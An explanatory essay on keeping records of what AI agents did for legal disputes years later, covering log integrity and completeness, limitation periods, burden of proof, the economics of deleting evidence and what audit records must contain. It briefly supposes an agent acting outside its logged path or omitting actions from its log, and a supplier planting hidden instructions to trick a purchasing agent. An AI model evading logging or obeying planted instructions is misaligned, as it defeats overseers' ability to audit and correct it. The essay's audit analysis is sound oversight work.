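# Preserving evidence of what AI agents did, for disputes that come years later

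## Why a dispute may arrive after the records are gone

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email, changing a database or paying an invoice. Firms use agents to buy supplies, answer customers and move data between systems, and most of this work draws no complaint. When somebody does complain, possibly years later, the judge or arbitrator deciding the matter did not see what happened and depends on whatever records still exist.

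In an invented case, an employee of a manufacturing firm in England asks the firm's AI purchasing agent in March 2026 to find a part that the usual supplier has run out of. The agent finds a new supplier, orders the part and pays the invoice in advance. Nobody objects at the time. In 2030 new auditors come across the payment. The employee has left, and the directors say that the firm never authorized it. The supplier answers that it received an order and a payment from the firm and owes nothing.

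Both sides may believe what they say. In the spring of 2026, several parties held traces that could have shown which side was right.

### Who holds a trace of the payment

The payment was one turn of a loop. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set the loop out step by step in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A user gives an instruction. A program sends that instruction to a language model, along with other context such as descriptions of the available tools. The model returns output that points to a tool, the program calls the tool, and the result goes back to the model as fresh context. The cycle repeats until the model or the program reaches a stopping condition. (The draft has moved on: the IETF's page for *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* lists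 a working-group successor in its place.)

The model only produces text that requests a payment, and the harness, the program between the model and the firm's bank account, carries out the request. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness also records what happened during the run. This record, the agent log, is usually the fullest account of the run. For the supplier payment, it could include the employee's instruction, the web pages the agent read, every reply from the model, and the exact payee and amount. But the firm that runs the harness is a party to the dispute.

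The employee saw much less, only the instruction as typed and whatever the agent reported back. In 2030 that may survive in an old chat history, if the firm kept the employee's account after they left.

The model provider receives each request from the harness and returns each reply. Its copy of these exchanges would contain the model's request to pay the supplier, but it would not show that money moved unless the harness passed the bank's response back to the model in a later call. It should not contain the account's credentials, because Kasselman and colleagues bar the model from accessing any. The provider's copy is valuable because the firm cannot edit it. Dai and colleagues compared a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls with a ledger they had kept outside the harness, and every call matched byte for byte. The test covered only one provider and one set of experimental runs, but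 it suggests that such a copy is good evidence while it exists.

If the firm used an authorization server, that server issued the agent's permission to pay. Each such permission is a grant, and the server's log can record who approved it, when, and for which actions. This is the trace that bears most directly on what the directors say in 2030. But it doesn't show how the employee's request for a part, made in ordinary language, became a request for permission to pay a particular company. Kasselman and colleagues leave that translation outside the scope of their draft. An employee could honestly say "I asked for a part, I never approved that supplier" while the server holds a valid grant for the payment.

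The order probably went out through the firm's mail gateway, and the money through a payment gateway or bank. The action takes effect in these systems. In a teaching case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) about an agent that emails documents, the mail gateway logs each delivery and computes a hash of the attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A payment system needs at least the payee, the amount and the date. Neither system needs to keep the employee's instruction, and if a person and the agent share one account, the gateway's entry may not show which of them acted.

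Finally, the supplier, as the counterparty, has the order, its invoice, the receipt and perhaps a delivery note, all in the firm's name. It doesn't know what happened inside the firm, and it has its own reasons to keep some papers and discard others.

### An unchanged log and a complete one

A log is a list of entries, normally timestamped, that software writes as it works. How far anyone can rely on it depends on its integrity and completeness, which people often confuse. Integrity means the entries have not changed since the software wrote them, and completeness means every relevant event has an entry.

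Engineers have good tools for checking a log's integrity. One is the hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so a later edit breaks the chain from that point on. But a hash chain doesn't show whether the log is complete. Suppose the agent log for March 2026 lists three payments and the bank statement lists four. The chain can still verify, because nobody altered the three entries. Zhao works through the same puzzle with emails and finds three possible explanations: the agent acted outside the path that the harness logs, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the agent's account. The log alone can't show which is correct.

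Records can go missing without anyone being dishonest. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so the remaining record looks orderly despite the gap.

Completeness matters even more when the dispute is about something that did *not* happen, as this one is. Suppose the firm searches its authorization server in 2030 and finds no grant for the supplier payment. This proves that no one approved the payment only if the server's log is complete for the whole time in which someone could have approved it. If a storage migration in 2028 wiped a few hours of entries, the approval may have been among them. Zhao would then call the question undecidable, because a grant may have existed even though the log doesn't show one.

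### Two clocks

Record-keepers and claimants work to different timetables. The table sets some of the main periods beside the March 2026 payment.

| What the clock governs | Period | Effect on the March 2026 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's copy of a call | Usually weeks by default | Probably gone by the summer of 2026 |
| Logs of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act | At least six months | Duty not yet in force |
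| Records of US broker-dealers | Three or six years, by type | Does not bind a manufacturer |
| Disputing a card payment | Usually months | Closed long before 2030 |
| Suing on a simple contract, England and Wales | Six years | Open until March 2032 |
| Suing over a defective product, EU | Three years from knowledge, ten from marketing | Does not cover this firm |

Section 5 of the *Limitation Act 1980* sets the contract period, barring an action on a simple contract brought more than six years after the cause of action accrued. If the firm claims that somebody broke a contract by making the payment, the six years run from March 2026, whether or not anybody had noticed. A claim in 2030 would be well within time, but under a typical default retention period, the provider's copy would have been deleted about four years earlier.

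The AI Act does not close the gap, because its minimum period for keeping logs is six months, far shorter than six years. According to Zhao, the logging duty does not start until 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, and whether an agent counts as one depends on what it does.

For consumers the second clock can run much longer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, counts software as a product. An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to sue ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear and the person could not sue within ten. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year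 period for the modified product, which could matter a good deal for agents because their software changes often. The manufacturing firm cannot use the directive, which protects natural persons, excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026. The directive comes closer to covering a family whose home assistant, bought in 2027, destroys their photographs, because it counts the destruction of private data as damage.

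These periods limit when a claimant may start a claim, and the hearing comes later. *High Court hands down judgment on Jaffé v Greybull Capital LLP* (Wilberforce Chambers, 2024) describes a claim for about £12 million over what one person said at a meeting in 2016. The insolvency administrator of Wirecard, a German payments company, alleged that the statement was deliberately false and had led Wirecard's bank to extend credit to an airline. The High Court's judgment, *Jaffé -v- Greybull Capital and others* (2024), has a 2020 case number and is dated 7 October 2024, about eight years after the meeting. On the same timetable, a judge would be reading the supplier's invoice in 2034.

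The judge in that case heard two witnesses who contradicted each other, thought them equally honest, and dismissed the claim. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the witnesses accepted that they remembered little or nothing reliable without documents to prompt them. The judge drew on an earlier commercial case, *Gestmin* (2013), in which the court advised judges to put little if any weight on recollections of conversations and to work from documents and known or probable facts.

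An agent is a poor witness to its own past actions. Unless the harness saved something, the model retains nothing of the run, and by 2030 the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model. Someone can still ask an agent why it paid a supplier, and it will produce a fluent answer. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) argues that such an answer is worth very little in a dispute. Neely is a commentator and has no data on this, but the reasoning holds because the answer is new text, written after the event.

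### Four questions for the tribunal

A tribunal would have to break the claim "the firm never authorized the payment" into parts, because the evidence for each part is stored in a different place and lasts for a different length of time.

The bank and the supplier can probably establish between them when money moved from the firm's account to the supplier's, and how much. This is the part of the record most likely to survive until 2030.

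To decide who authorized the agent's action, the tribunal needs the employee's instruction and the grant, if there was one. Zhao treats a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window as evidence only that the interface logged a confirmation under somebody's account. Neither a click nor a grant shows what the person understood at the time.

The firm may have required two signatures for any new supplier. To check whether the payment broke that rule, the tribunal needs the purchasing policy as it stood in March 2026, which the firm may have rewritten several times by 2030. It also needs the fields the rule depends on. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows three answers to whether an action met a policy: it complied, it violated the policy, or the record is insufficient to tell. If even one of those fields is missing, such as the second signature, the tribunal can't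 tell whether the payment complied, however many other events the log contains.

Logs help establish who is responsible for an agent's action, but they do not settle it. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that runs from the user through the agent to a tool and an outside service. In their example, one agent hands a task to another, and the log shows the second agent's call but omits the first agent's request, so the origin of the task is lost. Contracts then largely determine who pays. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies that buy these systems, gives the example of an agent that wrongly authorizes a supplier payment. Under many standard technology contracts, the customer bears that loss even if it configured the agent correctly. The same contracts may give the customer no right to see the technology supplier's logs, so it could be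 answerable for a payment it has no means to explain.

### When the evidence is silent

Courts cannot leave a case undecided because the records are gone. If the evidence does not establish a fact, the party with the burden of proving it loses on that point, and the court treats the fact as not having happened. Lord Hoffmann described this rule in the House of Lords in *In re B (Children)* (2008). He said "there is no room for a finding that it might have happened", and compared the rule to a binary system in which a fact in issue has the value 1 or 0.

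In civil cases, whoever brings the claim generally has to prove it, usually on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. The same missing log can therefore hurt either side, depending on who sues. If the firm sues to get its money back, it has to prove that the payment was unauthorized. If the firm had held back a final instalment and the supplier sued for it, the supplier would have to prove that there was an order binding the firm.

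A party with the burden of proof can sometimes win on thin evidence. The High Court's *Kairos Shipping Ltd & Anor v Enka & Co LLC & Ors* (2016) concerned a cargo ship that burned and sank in deep water, where nobody had inspected the wreck. The cargo's insurer said that the owner had ordered the sinking. Mr Justice Teare warned that with so little evidence the cause might stay in doubt, and that the insurer might fail for that reason. But he also held that a court may infer what happened from the circumstances, without a full account, and he inferred that the owner was behind the sinking. Such a grave accusation still needs strong proof. If the firm alleged in 2030 that the supplier had planted hidden instructions to trick the agent, the firm would need more than a suspicious invoice, and the obvious place to look would be the web pages that the agent read in March 2026.

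Legislators can also shift the burden of proof. Under the European Union's product liability directive, the claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant may rebut either presumption. But the duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that deleted its logs on schedule, years before anybody complained, could argue that it had nothing left to disclose. The directive's articles do not specify whether that argument succeeds.

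## The economics of who gains when evidence decays

When a court cannot establish a fact, it treats it as not having happened, so losing a record usually helps the side that does not have the burden of proof. Suppose customers bring 100 claims that companies' AI agents did something wrong, and the companies operating the agents were at fault in 30 of them. If every log survives and is enough to decide its case, 30 customers win. If half of the logs disappear at random and there is no other evidence, about 15 of those customers lose claims they should have won. The operators in the other 70 cases lose nothing, because the customers suing them could not have proved fault anyway.

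If the operators had to prove their innocence instead, all 30 at fault would lose, and so would about 35 innocent ones.

The decay in this example is random, as when a disk fails, so the surviving logs are a fair sample of the missing ones. Decay is selective when one party chooses what survives, and the surviving logs can then mislead. For example, if an operator saves the good runs and deletes the bad ones, its archive will show only good runs. In practice the line between the two is blurry. A rule that deletes every log after 30 days treats good and bad runs alike. But if a complaint arrives on day 20 and the operator saves only the logs that help its case, the rule will delete the rest automatically, and the decay becomes selective.

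### When a court can read silence as guilt

Two economics papers from 1981 explain why hiding bad evidence may be pointless. In one, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman imagined a seller of boxed apples who knows how many are in each box and can be vague about the number but cannot lie. A box holds up to 100. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so the seller discloses the true number.

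Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. If communication is free and the buyer can detect withholding, the buyer assumes anything missing is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom suggested that the same kind of model could describe courtroom battles.

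Suppose five operators of AI agents each hold a log, and a court that read the logs would put the operators' chances of being at fault at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If all five stay silent, the court can't tell them apart and assigns each the average, 50%. The operators at 10% and 30% look better if they produce their logs, so they do. The average among the other three is then 70%, so the operator at 50% produces its log too. That leaves an average of 80%, so the operator at 70% does the same. Only the operator at 90% is still silent, and the court can treat its silence as an admission.

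This depends on conditions that disputes over agents often don't meet. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a court may not know whether an operator still has its log. If logs really do expire, the operator can believably say that this one did.

Checking also has to be easy. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is not. A log that the operator wrote and could have edited is closer to the doctor's claim. Handing over a log can also harm the operator, since it may contain trade secrets or other customers' data, and an innocent operator might stay silent for that reason alone.

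A buyer of apples can pay a little less for each doubt, but a civil court usually finds for one side or the other. In the example with five operators, if they all stay silent, the average chance of fault is 50%, which doesn't meet the standard of "more likely than not". The customers lose, so no operator has any reason to produce a log, and the chain of disclosures never starts.

Heavier penalties for withholding evidence may not bring out more of it. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when either the damages or the chance of getting caught rises. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. This may not carry over to lawsuits, because a court isn't buying anything.

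### What a missing log implies

How much a court can infer from a missing log depends on how often innocent operators lose theirs. Suppose that 30% of operators facing claims were at fault and that all of these have lost their logs, by accident or on purpose. Of the 70% who were innocent, a fifth have also lost theirs, which is 14% of the total. If the court knows only that the log is missing, the probability that the operator was at fault is

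0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14) ≈ 68%.

On these numbers, a missing log would be enough to meet the civil standard. Now suppose that shorter default retention periods raise the share of innocent operators without logs from 20% to 50%. The probability becomes

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) ≈ 46%,

and the customer loses. The operators at fault did nothing differently. They benefit because more innocent operators now look just like them. The tipping point is an innocent loss rate of about 43%.

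The figures are invented, and they rest on several assumptions:

- The court knows both loss rates and the share of operators at fault. A real court would have to guess at all three.
- The missing log is the only evidence. A bank statement or an email could easily matter more.
- Surviving logs are accurate, so an innocent operator that still has its log can clear itself.
- Every operator at fault has lost its log. If only 60% had, the first figure would fall from 68% to 56%, though the other 40% would have logs that showed their fault.

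The result also depends on the starting share of operators at fault. If that share were only 10%, an operator with a missing log would have about a 36% chance of being at fault, even at the lower innocent loss rate of 20%. Whatever the starting share, an operator at fault is five times as likely as an innocent one to have a missing log when the innocent loss rate is 20%, and only twice as likely when it is 50%.

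The loss rates would probably also depend on how courts treat missing logs, and either approach could sustain itself. If courts held missing logs against operators, innocent operators would take more care to keep theirs, which would make the inference more reliable. Innocent operators would have less reason to keep logs if courts ignored missing ones, and the courts would then be right to ignore them.

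### To keep or to delete

*Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) considers a manufacturer deciding whether to destroy documents about its product's safety. Conscience aside, the manufacturer destroys them if it expects to lose more by keeping them than by destroying them. The expected loss from keeping them depends on the damages at stake and the chance that the documents would decide the case. The expected loss from destroying them includes any penalty, the expense of fighting it, and the effort of hiding the destruction.

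The same reasoning fits an operator with a year of agent logs. Let *C* be the cost of storage, *p* the chance of a dispute, *L* the liability if the operator loses, and *S* the sanction for improper deletion. The operator's chance of losing the dispute is *k* if the log survives and *n* if it is gone, and *d* is the chance that somebody detects the deletion and a court punishes it. Then

cost of keeping = *C* + *p* × *k* × *L*

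cost of deleting = *p* × (*n* × *L* + *d* × *S*).

The table uses invented values: storage costs £50, the chance of a dispute is 5%, the liability is £100,000 and the sanction is £200,000.

| Operator's situation | *k* | *n* | *d* | Keeping | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it was at fault, deletes to avoid a claim | 90% | 30% | 10% | £4,550 | £2,500 |
| Knows it was innocent, deletes on schedule | 5% | 30% | 0% | £300 | £1,500 |
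| Innocent, and courts ignore missing logs | 5% | 5% | 0% | £300 | £250 |
| Does not know, deletes on schedule | 30.5% | 30% | 0% | £1,575 | £1,500 |
| Does not know, and courts ignore missing logs | 30.5% | 5% | 0% | £1,575 | £250 |

The operator at fault deletes its log unless the chance of punishment exceeds about 30% or the sanction exceeds £610,000. The innocent operator keeps its log as long as courts might hold a missing one against it. Once courts ignore missing logs, it deletes its log too, to save on storage costs.

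The last two rows are probably the most realistic, because a firm normally sets its retention period before the agent has done anything. Such a firm does about as well keeping logs as deleting them if courts hold missing logs against it, and much better deleting them if courts don't. (The 30.5% is an average that assumes fault in 30% of disputes.) The model leaves out the value of logs for finding and fixing faults, which could lead a firm to keep them when the choice is otherwise close.

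In American practice, the chance of punishment for scheduled deletion is close to zero. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) explains that a firm risks prosecution if it destroys documents to impede a particular investigation, but typically faces no sanction if it has no investigation in mind, even if the documents would have been crucial evidence in a later case. Firms had to pay to destroy paper records, whereas the operator of an agent only has to change a setting. Rambus, a chip maker, allegedly held an annual "shred day", at least once with pizza, beer and champagne. The auditor Arthur Andersen dismissed some of the employees who handled its shredding, and documents piled up that its own policy required it to destroy.

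Raising the penalties has an inherent weakness, because it gives people who still destroy evidence a stronger reason to hide the destruction. Sanchirico thinks adverse inferences and shifts in the burden of proof are weaker still, since they only make the wrongdoer more likely to pay the damages it was trying to escape. Suppose the only punishment for deletion by the at-fault operator in the table is an inference that raises its chance of losing from 30% back to 90%. Even if the court detects every deletion, deleting the evidence still costs the operator less than keeping it, at £4,500 compared with £4,550.

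Sanchirico would keep sanctions but put more effort into making the destruction of evidence useless. One way is to encourage employees to keep their own copies, which they can later trade for leniency. For agents, copies held by model providers and banks could serve a similar purpose. If an outside copy of the log survived half the time, the operator at fault would gain half as much from deleting its own. If the surviving copy also exposed the deletion, raising the chance of the £200,000 sanction to 50%, deleting would leave the operator £8,000 worse off on average, so it would keep its log.

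Courts have a reason to concentrate on destruction shortly before or during a lawsuit. Sanchirico argues in *Evidence Tampering* that a firm has trouble choosing what to destroy years earlier because it can't tell which documents will matter. That difficulty protects evidence much less when a firm can delete everything at little expense. The firm loses the helpful logs along with the harmful ones, but it may be able to accept that loss if the other side has the burden of proof.

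Sanchirico is less alarmed by destroyed evidence than most writers, on the view that trials exist mainly to influence how people behave beforehand and only secondarily to find out what happened. If higher penalties stop a firm that was only just willing to destroy its documents, the firm swaps one cost for another of about the same size, so its incentive to make a safe product barely changes. The penalties are useful because they make misconduct more expensive for firms that keep destroying evidence, and moderate enforcement may achieve most of this effect. But the argument assumes that cover-ups are expensive, and automatic deletion is cheap and usually lawful. The argument also offers little to an individual customer who has a good claim but cannot prove it.

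### Innocent parties and old claims

The innocent operators at the start of this section lost nothing without their logs because there was no other evidence to explain. In a real dispute, the customer may have a suspicious invoice or a half-remembered phone call, which the operator may need its log to explain.

Users are in a worse position, because they rarely control how long anyone keeps the logs. In the supplier dispute, the directors might decide in 2030 that the employee must have approved the payment. The original instruction would show that the employee asked only for a part, but if the firm's chat history is gone, the employee's only evidence is their own account.

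Keeping everything also harms some people. Suppose that searching several years of agent logs costs an operator £20,000. A claimant with a hopeless case can offer to settle for £10,000, and the operator saves money by paying. Long retention can also discourage people from writing things down. Sanchirico quotes a manual in which the railway company Union Pacific told its accident investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". An operator that must keep its logs for six years could respond by recording much less.

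Limitation periods are partly an answer to these problems. *Evidence Tampering* mentions them only in passing, as rules designed with the half-lives of evidence in mind, and doesn't spell out the economic case. If the usable evidence about an event halves every two years, an eighth of it is left after six. As evidence decays, trials eventually go wrong so often that they are no longer worth their cost, and a deadline lets everybody stop storing records for claims that will probably never come. The deadline also limits how much claimants can gain from selective decay by waiting to sue until the records that would help the defendant are gone.

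This case assumes that evidence fades gradually, as memories do. But an agent log with a default retention period of 30 days stays complete until it is deleted, and a contract claim stays open for almost six years after that. Legislators could close the gap by shortening the time to sue, but that would hurt people who could not have discovered the harm sooner. Otherwise, someone has to keep the records longer.

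### Who pays when the loss is innocent

Any remedy for missing records will sometimes apply to a loss that was nobody's fault. The table compares how the main remedies treat such losses in a claim against an operator.

| Remedy | Who suffers from an innocent loss | Cost even when every log survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | A claimant with a good case | None |
| Reversed burden of proof | An innocent operator | More weak claims |
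| Adverse inference | An innocent operator, if the court misjudges the loss | Few, until a log goes missing |
| Mandatory retention | The operator, through a penalty, and often the claimant too | Storage and privacy |
| Deposit with a third party | Nobody, while the deposited copy survives | Fees and privacy |

A reversed burden is simple, and it makes sense where the operator chose the retention period and could have chosen a longer one at little expense. But it also catches operators who lost evidence innocently, and it catches more of them when such losses are common. With the earlier figures, out of 100 operators it catches the 30 at fault and 14 innocent ones. After the move to shorter defaults, it catches 35 innocent operators, which is more than it catches correctly. A small firm that relies on its software vendor's default settings would have good reason to complain. If the reversed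 burden fell on users, a user accused of authorizing an action would have even better reason, and payments law often puts the burden on the payment company instead.

An adverse inference lets the court consider why the log is missing, and the legal tests usually depend on whether the party had a duty to keep it and on the party's state of mind. These tests protect some innocent operators, but they also let off operators at fault whose logs expired on schedule. In *Evidentiary Foul Play*, Nance argues that courts should let juries draw these inferences far less often, because the inferences are ambiguous and risk prejudice, and because policing the parties' pretrial conduct is the judge's job. The ambiguity is a serious problem for agent logs, since the difference between 68% and 46% depends on a loss rate that no juror is likely to know.

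Mandatory retention has a limited direct benefit for the claimant. If a server burns down, the regulator can fine the operator, but the claimant still has no log. The larger benefit is that a missing log becomes stronger evidence of fault. If a legal duty cut the innocent loss rate to 5%, a missing log would imply fault with a probability of about 90%, and reversing the burden of proof would wrongly hold three or four operators in 100 liable instead of 35. Mandatory retention therefore works better combined with one of the rules about proof than on its own.

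Depositing logs with a third party is the best remedy for innocent operators and claimants, because either can use the outside copy when the operator's log is gone. If the third party loses its copy as well, the party with the burden of proof loses the case, as before. Deposit also puts at risk everyone whose messages and purchases are in the logs, since another organization now holds them and somebody could steal them from it. Depositing only a hash of each log would avoid most of that exposure, but a hash can only be used to verify a log that somebody still has.

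## What a record must contain to settle a claim

A log can survive for years and still be useless in a dispute. An entry that reads "payment tool called, success, 14:02" shows that the purchasing agent paid somebody, but not whom, how much or with whose approval. Nian and colleagues (April 2026) and Zhao and colleagues (October 2026) try to define what a record must contain to settle a claim. The two papers share several authors and the second builds on the first, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

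### What a verdict on one action needs

Nian and colleagues start from the finding an auditor must deliver: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a policy, who was responsible, and how far anyone can trust the evidence. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, which gives them five "dimensions". The table applies these to the supplier payment.

| Dimension | What the record must show | How the payment record could fall short |
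|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it | It shows a call to the payment tool but no payee |
| Lifecycle coverage | The steps around the action, such as retries and approvals | It leaves out a first attempt that a spending limit blocked |
| Policy checkability | The fields that the rule depends on | It has no field for a second signature |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the action back to whoever started the task | It doesn't show which person or agent chose the supplier |
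| Evidence integrity | That nobody has changed the entries | Anyone in the finance team could have edited it |

The first dimension has two measures, coverage and fidelity, because a log can list every action and still omit most of the details of each one. If all 100 of an agent's payments appear in the log, but each entry has only two of the eight fields needed to reconstruct the payment, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

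The paper's main formal result concerns structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Each check has one of three outcomes: comply, violate or undecidable. If even one field that the rule needs is missing from every entry that could be relevant, the outcome is undecidable.

Nian and colleagues admit this result is not deep, but it matters to anyone designing a log. If the format has no place for a second signature, no one can tell from the log whether any rule that depends on one was followed.

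As stated, the result is slightly too strong. Suppose the purchasing policy requires two signatures and a supplier from an approved list, and the record is missing the signature field. If the payee was not on the list, the payment broke the policy regardless of the signatures. When a rule's requirements must all hold, a missing field makes it impossible to establish compliance, but the record may still show a violation.

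Some rules cannot be checked this way. If a rule forbids an agent from disclosing information that could identify a customer, for example, somebody has to read the message and judge whether it does. Nian and colleagues also do not formally prove that their five dimensions are sufficient.

Speed is a weak reason to leave fields out of a record. Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, records the full arguments, the output and the policy decision. In reported tests, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply. Its records were less complete on responsibility, because they showed which component made the call but not the whole chain of requests behind it.

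### Turning a statement into a checkable claim

Operators usually make claims about many actions at once, such as "a person approves every external email". For Zhao and colleagues, such a claim is auditable only if it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
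- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claimant has to fix all four before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise an operator could look through its records and then choose whichever version of the claim the records support. Zhao and colleagues adapt the idea from professional auditing, where a practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting a job. The claim "our agent is safe" would fail this check before anyone opened a log.

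The claim about emails needs rewriting too. In the paper's teaching case, the firm's policy P-7 applies to emails with attachments that the agent sends outside the firm. Each email must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. The auditable claim is that every such email in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the original claim because it excludes emails without attachments, and P-7 lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

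The records contradict the claim that every email in scope followed the policy if they show that one of those emails violated it. They support the claim if there is evidence that they captured every email in scope and each one conformed. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### The same claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues invented the case's records and ran no agent. The records put the auditor in five positions.

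In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets it email any domain and includes an approval step. A configuration shows what an agent could do but not what it did, so the auditor can't settle the claim.

State B concerns an email of 4 March. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant for that recipient and attachment. The agent log records that the email was sent under the same grant three seconds later, and the mail gateway logged the delivery a second after that, with a matching hash. These three separately written records are consistent, so this email met the policy. The claim about March as a whole remains unsettled until the auditor has matched every other delivery.

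In State C, an email with an attachment went to a press address on 6 March. Someone's account had confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the authorization server has no grant for it, and the server's log is complete for the period when anyone could have issued one. The email therefore violated P-7, and this one violation contradicts the claim for the whole month. The user may well have wanted to send the email, which is consistent with the verdict.

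State D is the case described earlier in which an hour of server logs was lost, so the auditor cannot determine whether the email was a violation. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, but the auditor should report the lost logs as a separate failing.

In State E, the earlier puzzle, a signed log passes every check but lists three emails, while the gateway recorded four. The auditor can't tell from these records whether the agent sent the fourth email, but probably could have if the gateway had also recorded which program sent each one.

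### Why one exception can refute a claim

In the proofs by Zhao and colleagues, a "world" is one possible history of the month together with the records it left. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. By the same-records lemma, if two worlds give a sound rule identical records but the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

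If a claim is true in one possible world and false in another, but both worlds leave identical records, then the verdict based on those records must be the same in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

Suppose an agent sends three emails in a month, the third without a grant, and the agent log omits the third. Nobody who reads only that log can tell this month from one in which the agent sent two emails, both with grants.

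One authenticated email is enough to refute the claim if a complete grant log has no grant for it, because the claim is then false whatever any missing records contained. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out any hidden violation. If the record contains 400 emails from March, the auditor has to establish that all 400 were authorized and have a reason to believe that the firm sent no others.

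Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for support from the lemma. The first is coverage, which requires evidence that would reveal any unrecorded violation. This evidence usually comes from a second writer, a party or process outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. Without one, a violation that the agent leaves out of its log could be added to any world in which the claim is true, and the records would stay the same, so the lemma applies. A mail gateway works as a second writer if every email has to pass through it. The auditor can then check for deliveries that the agent log omits and for agent log entries that the gateway log does not confirm.

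The second condition is approval of the particular action. If the policy requires a person to approve each action along with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient or the amount, independent records have to show that approval. Zhao and colleagues call these details effect-setting arguments. If the recorded approval omits the recipient, the records can't rule out that nobody approved that recipient. People can approve emails in a batch, as long as the approval lists what is in the batch. Having to approve each email separately may lead them to approve everything without checking.

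Completeness beyond integrity is the third, since a log that omits an email can still pass every check on its signatures and hash chain.

All three conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. For example, a mail gateway does not provide full coverage if the agent can bypass it.

### When the second writer is wrong

These proofs assume that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them. They also assume that independent writers are accurate, that the agent's team cannot alter those writers' records, and that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. Zhao and colleagues do not work through what happens when an independent writer makes a mistake, but it is fairly easy to see from the definitions.

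If the gateway misses an email that had no grant, a false claim can come out as supported. If the authorization server silently loses a grant, a proper email looks like a violation, and a true claim comes out as contradicted. The second error may be the more dangerous one, because a single exception decides the verdict for the whole month. Suppose the server loses one grant in 1,000 without leaving a trace, and the firm sends 400 emails, all properly approved. The chance that at least one of their grants is missing is

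1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

About a third of compliant months would then look like violations. An auditor who finds one exception should look for other evidence of the approval before treating it as a violation. In the email case, the server issues each grant as a signed token, so if the agent kept a copy, the signature could show that the server issued a grant missing from its log.

The three logs in the email case are independent only in a limited sense, because their writers all belong to the same firm. IT supplies the gateway's log and the identity team supplies the server's. That may be good enough for checking up on the team that runs the agent, but in a lawsuit between the firm and an outsider, one party controls all three logs.

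### Which fields to keep

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that stores eight fields for each action. Those fields are the first eight rows of the table below, and the last two rows are additions needed for the supplier dispute. The other columns show the minimum audit fields in the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues and the mandatory fields in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another draft submitted to the IETF.

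| Field | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Kasselman and colleagues | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action the model proposed | Tool and arguments | Action, without arguments | Separate entry only for some actions of high-risk systems |
| Policy check | Verdict and policy version | Authorization decision | Policy reference optional |
| Human approval | Approver, prompt shown and time | Authorization decision | Optional |
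| Action the software ran | Exact command and parameters | No separate field | Tool name and hash of the parameters |
| Effects | Result, change or error | No | Outcome category and hash of the response |
| Context | Hashes of sources, earlier tool outputs | No | Hash of the input optional |
| Software versions | Hashes of agent, tools and packages | No | Agent version; model optional |
| Delegation | Requesting agent and scope of its authority | User or system behind the agent | Agent receiving the task and hash of the task |
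| User's original instruction | No separate field | No | Hash of the input optional |
| Writer of the entry | Recorder's identity | No | Yes, if not the agent |

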